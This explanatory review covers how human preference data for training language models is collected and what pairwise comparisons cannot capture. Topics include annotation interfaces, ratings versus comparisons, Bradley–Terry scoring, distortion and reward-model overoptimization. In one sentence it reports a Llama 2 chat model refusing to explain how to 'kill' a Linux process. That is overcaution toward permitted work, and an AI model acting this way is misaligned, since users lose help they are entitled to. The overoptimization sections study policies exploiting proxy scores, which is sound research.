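ImageNet's own annotators ticked images in a grid, which resembles the list form, so they may also have overlooked some good images. This did little harm because ImageNet left those images out. Such oversights would do more harm in a dataset that counted every unticked box as a "no". Smyth and colleagues point out that a blank box can mean that the item doesn't apply, that the person is undecided or that they never noticed it.

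### How the labelling screen affects the trained model

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether differences like these affect the models trained on the labels. They recruited 917 annotators through Prolific, an online platform, to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the screen. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

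The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, separately on the labels from each version. They tested the models on 750 tweets held back from training, using labels from all five versions. The accuracy figures below are averages over ten training runs and give equal weight to cases where annotators applied the label and cases where they didn't.

| Version of the screen | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
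|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

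The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, which is consistent with the survey experiments. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it takes the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets for one label before starting on the other, they applied each label less often if it came second. The researchers suggest the annotators may have been tired by then.

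The models' predictions also differed. Kern and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On offensive language, the four models trained on labels from separate questions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the model trained on single-screen labels at only 0.68 to 0.75. The single-screen model was also the least accurate on offensive language across the test sets, so its low accuracy is not explained only by most of the test labels coming from other versions. On hate speech, it did not stand out.

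Models did no better on test labels collected with the same version of the screen as their training labels than on test labels from other versions. This suggests that the screens mainly changed how readily or consistently annotators applied the labels, and did not lead the models to learn different definitions of offensive. The experiment can't show which screen gave the best labels, because there is no agreed list of which tweets are offensive.

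### Seeing two options together

Psychologists distinguish between joint evaluation, where people see options side by side, and separate evaluation, where they see one option alone. People sometimes prefer one option when they see both and rate the other higher when they see each alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, attributes these reversals to features that are hard to judge without a comparison. For example, few readers could say whether eight sources are a lot for a chatbot's reply to cite, but eight looks thorough next to a reply that cites four.

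Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, apply this to choices whose results people later experience. People often compare options side by side when choosing but live with only one, so they may expect a difference to matter more than it will.

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, repeated two of the original experiments. In one, people imagined having sold 80, 160 or 240 books. Those who saw the numbers together predicted larger differences in happiness than appeared among people who each considered only one. They did not exaggerate the difference between scenarios that differed in kind and not just in amount. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications records the overall result as mixed.

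An annotator who compares two replies is in joint evaluation, while a user who receives one reply is usually in separate evaluation. A reply may therefore win because it is slightly longer or more confident, even though a user who saw it alone would never notice the difference. If the result about book sales carries over, annotators will probably exaggerate differences of degree, such as length, more than differences of kind, such as whether the reply answers the question at all. This is only a prediction, because the experiments did not involve chatbot replies.

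Comparing replies can also reveal errors that matter to the user. If two replies give different dates for the same battle, the annotator knows that at least one is wrong. A user who sees only one reply doesn't see the conflict.

### Rating replies and comparing them

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same replies. Annotators rated single replies from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators saw the replies in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which reply in each pair had the higher score.

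The two methods gave the same verdict on only 40.6% of the 500 pairs judged by people. Unrelated verdicts with the same share of ties would have matched on about 33%. But the methods produced different winners in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other produced a winner.

Much of this mismatch between ratings and comparisons may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's comparison matched the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons match about 63% of the time. The mismatches were also concentrated among replies of similar quality, where people would be least consistent anyway.

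Their second experiment gives better evidence that the format itself matters. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, supplied both. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People compared the chosen replies with those of an older OpenAI model.

In these comparisons, Alpaca's ordinary replies won 33.9% of the time, replies picked by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and replies picked by the comparison-trained one won 45.1%. When people instead rated each reply alone, both reward models improved on Alpaca by only 4 or 5 points, and the comparison-trained one no longer led. The test used 553 prompts, so a six-point lead is near the edge of what chance could produce. The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the judging, which makes chance a less likely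 explanation.

The evidence is less clear on which features of a reply count for more in ratings and which count for more in comparisons. Bansal and colleagues say in their summary that people gave denser replies higher ratings but favoured accuracy in comparisons. In one of their examples, however, the denser reply won the comparison and got the lower rating.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by giving replies features that should not affect how they are judged. The judges were four open language models, not people. The researchers recorded which of two replies each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing reply to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The judges switched to the rewritten reply about 35% of the time when comparing the two, but the order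 changed only about 9% of the time when they rated each reply separately.

Some of those switches may have been justified, because the questions were open-ended and a rewrite can make a reply clearer. A second test avoids most of this problem by using prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The judges were told to consider only the formatting. When both replies followed every instruction, the judges called a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of comparisons, depending on the model, but gave the two replies identical ratings 84.6% to 93.2% of the time.

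The judges could tell good replies from bad ones, so their many ties did not come from giving everything the same rating. When one reply broke some of the instructions, they usually identified the better reply in both comparisons and ratings. When the researchers made the faulty reply more assertive, accuracy fell sharply in comparisons but held steady in ratings.

The closest human figures come from Bansal and colleagues, whose annotators called a tie in 30.9% of comparisons and gave equal ratings in 40.8% of pairs. This difference is in the same direction as in the language models but far smaller. The replies were not matched for quality, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Tripathi and colleagues also cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that assertive wording influenced people. It is therefore plausible that irrelevant features affect human comparisons more than human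 ratings, but the 35% and 9% figures apply only to these language models.

A third reply can also change how judges rank the other two. Tripathi and colleagues asked two other language models to rank three replies, then replaced one. The order of the two unchanged replies reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. The Boltzmann model described earlier doesn't allow for this, because its odds of choosing one option over another depend only on those two options' values.

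Ratings have the opposite weakness and can miss real differences. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to suggest explanations from incomplete evidence, such as accident records. When another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5, the 15 models' scores fell within one point of one another. Comparisons separated the models much more clearly. A method that rarely gives ties will separate models whether or not they really differ, but here the comparisons also agreed strongly with human experts.

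### Confirming a machine's suggestion

Annotators increasingly start with a label suggested by a model, which can pull their judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers given a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. When several answers are reasonable, a shift towards the model's answer is not clearly a correction. The study does not establish whether experts would be more willing to reject a suggestion.

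Photographs usually have a clearer right answer, so a change towards the model's label could well be an improvement. The recheck by Kisel and colleagues covered images on which their new labels contradicted ImageNet's. For each image, annotators saw four candidate labels, from ImageNet, the first round of relabelling, GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without their sources.

When GPT-4o's label differed from the first-round label, annotators often accepted GPT-4o's. Among images with a single new label, they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to the existing one in 52.6% of cases, and kept at least part of the first-round label without adding GPT-4o's in 30.9%. Among images with several new labels, the figures were 49.5% and 47.5%.

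Annotators didn't know which label came from GPT-4o, so it's unlikely that they were simply deferring to it. They could also see the first round's answer and could have kept it. This suggests that many of the changes were real corrections.

But annotators may still have favoured labels on the screen over ones they would have had to think of themselves. Some changes may also have been due to inconsistency. The images were hard, and their first-round labels already differed from GPT-4o's, so if unsure annotators changed their answers at random, some of the new answers would match GPT-4o's.

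Kisel and colleagues describe no group that rechecked the images without suggestions. Such a group would show how often annotators change their minds unprompted. Another group could see a plausible but wrong label instead of GPT-4o's, and how often they accepted it would measure anchoring. Without those comparisons, the figure of about half is best read as an upper limit on the share of disputed labels that GPT-4o helped correct.

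## What can a choice between two answers not tell a model?

Careful annotators and well-designed screens would prevent many of the errors described so far. But choices between two replies leave out some kinds of information, and collecting more comparisons would not supply it.

### Scores without a zero point

Write $r(x,y)$ for a reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

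$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y^+$ is the reply the annotator chose and $y^-$ the other one, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen reply scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. If 73% of annotators prefer one reply, the average loss is lowest when that reply scores one point higher, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

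Now take two good replies with scores of 3 and 2, and two bad ones with scores of −7 and −8. Both gaps are one point, so the model predicts a 73% preference in both cases. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general proof, which takes one line. Add any number $c(x)$ to the scores of all replies to a prompt, and it cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

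Labels that record only which of two replies an annotator preferred can't show whether both replies are excellent or both are useless. A trained reward model still gives each reply a score, but the overall level of the scores for a given prompt comes from the network's starting parameters and how it generalizes.

For some purposes, the missing information doesn't matter. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model only has to rank replies correctly if it is used to pick the best one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that scores differing only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy.

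A choice between two answers doesn't show whether either is acceptable. This matters when a system could do something other than give its best available reply, such as pass the question to a person. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) studies systems that generate $N$ replies and return the one with the highest score. On hard prompts, this may just be the least bad reply. In the paper's experiments, the number of unacceptable replies that got through more than doubled as $N$ rose from 1 to 32, presumably because each extra reply gives the reward model another chance to overrate a bad one.

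Their remedy is to let annotators reject every reply. The reject option gets a fixed score of 0, so a reply with a positive score is one that people would usually accept. This separates the two pairs above. Annotators would reject both replies about 3.5% of the time when the scores are 3 and 2, and 99.9% of the time when they are −7 and −8. Rho and Lee generated replies in small batches until one scored high enough on the new scale, which cut the failures by 70% in a test based on film reviews.

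The new zero means "good enough for this prompt", and people expect more of a factual answer than of a limerick, so scores for different prompts are still not on one scale of quality. Annotation projects have sometimes collected judgments about whether answers were good enough and then thrown them away. According to Rho and Lee, annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark that neither response was valid, but its creators excluded those examples, much as ImageNet's creators discarded the "no" answers.

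Letting annotators declare a tie helps show how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first reply, 10% prefer the second and 30% see no difference. If the undecided must choose and do so at random, the data show a split of 75 to 25, as if everyone had a preference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that reward models trained on such forced choices can be far off in estimating the strength of people's preferences. Ties still don't show how good either reply is, because two excellent replies can tie and so can two useless ones.

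### Trade-offs between prompts

Training changes a model's answers to many prompts at once, and improving one answer can make another worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far more useful.

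The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how consistently people choose the improved answer. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so both improvements get about the same gap in scores. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such choices can find the best model for every possible combination of developer preferences and available models.

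They also checked whether real training involves trade-offs of this kind. They trained a policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of the examples ended higher than it began.

To show how much each improvement matters, five annotators gave about 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other. They reported that the question added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per example. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This was a rather easy test for the model trained on amounts, since it had trained on the quantity being predicted. The annotators also never had to spend any money.

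An amount of money still describes only the difference between two replies, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't change it. A developer who has to answer every prompt can accept this limit, because differences are enough to decide which improvements to make.

### Preferences that no set of scores can represent

So far the examples have assumed that scores exist and that training has to find them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop this assumption and start from the data, which are lists of prompts with a winning and a losing reply. Let $W_x(a,b)$ be the number of times reply $a$ beats reply $b$ on prompt $x$. For each pair, the data then determine how often each reply wins:

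$$\text{win rate of } a \text{ against } b = \frac{W_x(a,b)}{W_x(a,b) + W_x(b,a)}$$

Pukdee and colleagues call these win rates the conditional preference distribution. With unlimited data, a learner can determine them exactly for every pair that annotators compared.

Scores can reproduce these win rates only if every reply has a positive number $h(x,y)$ such that the odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are $h(x,y)/h(x,y')$. The score is then the logarithm of $h$. Such an $h$ always exists if the dataset builder draws winners and losers independently from two separate sources, such as good replies from one model and bad replies from another. It may not exist if someone writes the winning reply by editing the losing one.

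It also fails when preferences run in a circle, which can happen even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. Take three replies and three equally large groups of annotators:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the odds are 2 to 1 each time, and multiplying them around the circle gives 8. If each answer had a score $h$ and the odds were ratios of these scores, the product would have to be 1, because $\frac{h(A)}{h(B)} \times \frac{h(B)}{h(C)} \times \frac{h(C)}{h(A)}$ cancels.

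Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then settles on the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each pair is weighted by how often annotators compared it. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, A, B and C get the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split for every pair, even though a clear majority of annotators preferred one answer in each.

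The result is worse if annotators compare A with B and B with C but never A with C. Scores can then fit the data perfectly by placing A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. These gaps imply that 80% of people prefer A to C, when in fact only a third do. Testing the reward model on more comparisons of the same two kinds would not reveal the mistake. The guarantee therefore covers only pairs that annotators compared. Predictions about any other pair depend on the assumption that one set of scores fits everybody's choices.

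More data does not fix the error that arises when scores cannot represent the preferences. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points in that case, compared with 2.8 points when scores could represent the preferences.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on replies from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Models trained on the two safety-focused datasets were 74% and 75% accurate, compared with 78% for SHP and 82% for UltraFeedback itself. The safety datasets also did worst on a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. These results fit the theory, but they come from only four datasets, UltraFeedback had the advantage of supplying the test replies, and the test labels came from another reward model.

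Real reward models also compute every score from the same parameters, so they can't set each score freely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a proof that a model which scores replies by a weighted sum of their features can, in some cases, rank one reply below another even though every annotator prefers it. This happens when the weights that best fit the other comparisons get the unanimous one wrong.

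### How many people prefer a reply, and how much

When people disagree, the fitted scores also depend on which other replies were included in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and freely adjustable scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by how often each beats another drawn at random. Political scientists call this the Borda rule.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B. If we add C, a slightly clumsier version of B, 60% rank the replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats B and C 60% of the time each. Reply B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so B now ranks first by average win rate. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Whether B should rank first depends on how much each group cares, and the comparisons don't record that.

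Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value users can lose because of this omission. Each user values each reply at some number between 0 and 1, and the aim is a policy that maximizes the average value across users. A training method's *distortion* is the best achievable average divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get only a third of the value they could have had.

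Users choose according to their own Bradley–Terry models, with $\beta$ again measuring how reliably they pick the better option. Gölz and colleagues suggest a value of about 4.6, at which someone who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time. Here is a small example with that value:

| Group | Share of users | Value of reply A | Value of reply B | How often they choose A |
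|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 30% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Majority | 70% | 0 | 0.2 | 28.5% |

Reply A wins 49.7% of comparisons, so a reward model will score B slightly higher, even though A has an average value of 0.30 and B only 0.14. The minority who prefer A care five times as much as the majority, but that doesn't make them five times as likely to choose their favourite, because nobody can choose a reply more than 100% of the time.

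The same 49.7% could come from a population in which everyone is almost indifferent but slightly prefers B, and then B would be the right choice. No analysis of the win rate can distinguish these two populations.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

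This is about 2.34 for $\beta = 4.6$ and close to $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It uses no scores and treats training as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when people prefer its reply. The goal is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. For the circle of preferences above, that policy would give A, B and C a third of the time each.

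| Method | Distortion if the policy can change freely | Distortion if the policy must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without any limit if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently |

The exponential result comes from a case with three replies, A, B and C. Annotators see C far more often than the other two, so the scores of A and B mostly reflect how they do against C. But the starting policy almost never produces C, and training is allowed to change it only slightly. The trained policy therefore has to choose between A and B using scores that are little help in comparing them, and it can pick the much worse one.

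These are worst cases, and the exponential one relies on annotators seeing a very different mix of replies from the one the policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two mixes match, which is closer to common practice. Nash learning would also choose B in the example with two groups, since B wins more than half the time, and users would get less than half the value they could have had. Nash learning only ensures that the loss never gets much larger than that.

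Collecting more comparisons from each person can reduce this limitation. If someone compares the same two replies many times, their consistency shows how strongly they prefer one, since people change their answers more often when their preference is weak. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats this takes, but notes that they can be hard to get from one user. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

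Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators about strength directly, which still requires a way to compare one annotator with another. To put annotators on a common scale, they suggest dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth and in how people use numbers, but also any real difference in how much they care overall.

### Why developers compare anyway

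The main argument for comparisons is that people make them more reliably than they give scores. This isn't obvious, because scoring two items also ranks them, so scores should contain at least as much information as comparisons.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this reasoning on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They ran seven tasks with 100 people each and randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the higher number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Two of the tasks had no correct answers, so the figures for those are how often people disagreed.

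| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results (disagreement) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
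| Quality of advertising taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate every time, so people evidently don't compare two things by first scoring each one. But the advantage was smallest for judging taglines, which is probably the task most like judging a chatbot's replies.

A single comparison also contains less information than a single score, so comparisons don't necessarily give better estimates just because they are less noisy. Shah and colleagues worked out the worst-case error of the best possible estimate from $n$ scores and from $n$ comparisons. Both errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so which method is better depends on how noisy the two kinds of answer are and how widely the items differ in quality, not on the amount of data. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion.

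The theorem gives only rough limits. Even in the most favourable case, it guarantees an advantage for comparisons only when scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons, measured by standard deviation. When the difference in noise is smaller, Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers. Their theory also sets the average quality of the items to zero, because comparisons can't measure it, so failing to recover the true average never counts as an error.

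*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a language model is the judge, ranking replies by absolute scores is 4.5 times as noisy as comparing them directly. Experts graded 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and the language model Qwen3-14B then scored the pieces and compared them in pairs.

The figure of 4.5 is not very reliable. The model's scores explained only 0.3% of the variation in the experts' grades. Zhao and colleagues calculate the noise by dividing by the slope that relates the scores to the grades, which was only 0.028, so a small change in the slope would change the result a lot. The model's comparisons were also poor. It agreed with the experts on 55% of pairs that were one grade apart, which is the case the 4.5 comes from, and on only 56% of pairs that were four grades apart, which should have been the easiest. On those easiest pairs scoring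 was only 1.4 times as noisy as comparing, though there were just 53 of them. The results show that this model was bad at scoring creative writing and slightly less bad at comparing it, and they aren't evidence about human annotators.

The evidence from people is much stronger, and it justifies using comparisons to determine which of two replies is better. It doesn't resolve the earlier objections. Averaging over more annotators makes noisy scores more precise, but no number of comparisons will show whether both replies are unacceptable.

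### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators nearly always compare two replies to the same prompt, but Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason for this. They note that chatbot rankings can use thousands of comparisons per model, whereas each reply in a typical preference dataset appears in only one. A reward model can learn from so few comparisons only because it predicts scores from features that replies share, and it can do this just as well when the replies answer different prompts. They argue that comparing replies to different prompts leads to better reward models.

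Such comparisons would remove part of the ambiguity described at the start. If annotators compare a reply to prompt $x_1$ with a reply to prompt $x_2$, the gap in scores includes $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$, because the two constants no longer cancel. In the earlier example, people would almost always choose the reply with a score of 3 over the one with a score of −7. A reward model that scored both pairs at −7 and −8 would predict an even split and incur a large loss. With enough comparisons to link all the prompts, only one constant would remain for the whole dataset. The scores would then show which prompts the model answers badly compared with others, but not whether all of its answers are bad.

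It is less clear what annotators would be judging when they compare answers to different prompts. Someone asked whether a sonnet is better than a piece of tax advice might choose the more interesting subject. That bias would do little harm in training a policy, because it would mostly raise or lower the scores of all replies to a prompt together, and such shifts don't affect the optimal policy. For the same reason, knowing how high a prompt's replies score overall doesn't help the policy. Any benefit has to come from better estimates of the gaps between replies to the same prompt.

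Comparing answers across prompts also doesn't settle the trade-off between medical advice and spelling. An annotator could say that a correct medical answer is better than a well-spelled essay without saying whether correcting the medical answer matters more than fixing the essay's spelling. The annotator would have to compare those two improvements directly, which is close to what Whitfill and Slocum did when they asked for a price on each.

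## Why can a model rank answers well and still write badly?

A reward model only has to score the replies it is given, while a policy has to divide its probability among all the replies it could write. Training can move that probability to replies that no annotator judged.

In RLHF, developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

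Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the replies the policy writes. $\lambda$, which most papers call $\beta$, sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the replies on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from settling on a single high-scoring reply.

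This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible reply, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning.

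DPO avoids this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model like any other constant. That leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and the starting model:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

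Developers can minimize it on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling new replies.

### Replies that nobody compared

Suppose the starting model writes reply A 60% of the time, B 39.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time. Annotators have compared A with B, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. Nobody has compared C with either, and it is a strange reply that the reward model happens to score 8. The best policy writes C 59% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and about 4% of the time with $\lambda = 2$. The reward model ranks A and B correctly, so testing it on more pairs like these would not reveal the problem.

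*Coverage* is how well the compared replies represent the ones a policy might move to. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO and similar methods need comparisons that cover the replies of every possible policy, while reinforcement learning with fresh samples needs coverage only near the starting model. The formulas suggest why. The RLHF penalty is an average over the policy's own replies, so C counts toward it as soon as the policy starts writing C. The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the two compared replies, which don't include C.

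How much can a policy gain from a limited number of comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this for a simple model in which the true quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ replies, and the best guess for any other reply is just the average. A policy can therefore improve only by choosing well among replies that annotators compared, and its expected gain is at most

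$$s\,\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. Letting the policy move further from its start stops helping once $K$ exceeds the second term.

Experiments with real reward models showed the same slow growth, even though these models can generalize from compared replies to similar ones, which the independence assumption largely rules out. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of annotators and trained much smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model then picked the reply it scored highest from up to 8,192. The highest gain, as scored by the large model, closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although $\log M$ fitted nearly as well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$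 by only 40%.

### When more optimization makes replies worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had used a similar design to measure what happens when training goes too far. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from its comparisons. As a policy moved away from its start, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the start, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

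$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The first formula applies to choosing the best of $n$ replies, and the second to reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. In the first formula, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

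More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty did not change the gold score that policies had at a given distance from the start, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

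Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the broader problem "objective mismatch". Developers train a reward model to agree with held-out comparisons, train a policy to raise the reward model's score, and then evaluate the policy by other means, such as exam questions or user ratings. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. DPO merges the two training stages, but it can still produce a policy that does badly in the final evaluation.

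### Does pairwise accuracy predict a good policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the better reply higher. How well this works depends on what they use the reward model for.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct reply and three wrong ones. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results on tests where the reward model picked the best of 16 replies to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects.

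The results were different in reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers barely improved the policy. These had a different base model from the policy's or had been trained on different prompts.

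One explanation, from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, is that picking the best of several replies uses only the order of their scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of these scores raised to the power $-1/3$.

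They also took the reward model that defined the truth in their experiment and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. This extreme case ranked every pair correctly, but a policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial case, and the experiment included only a handful of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer training, an inaccurate reward model can also make the true reward fall.

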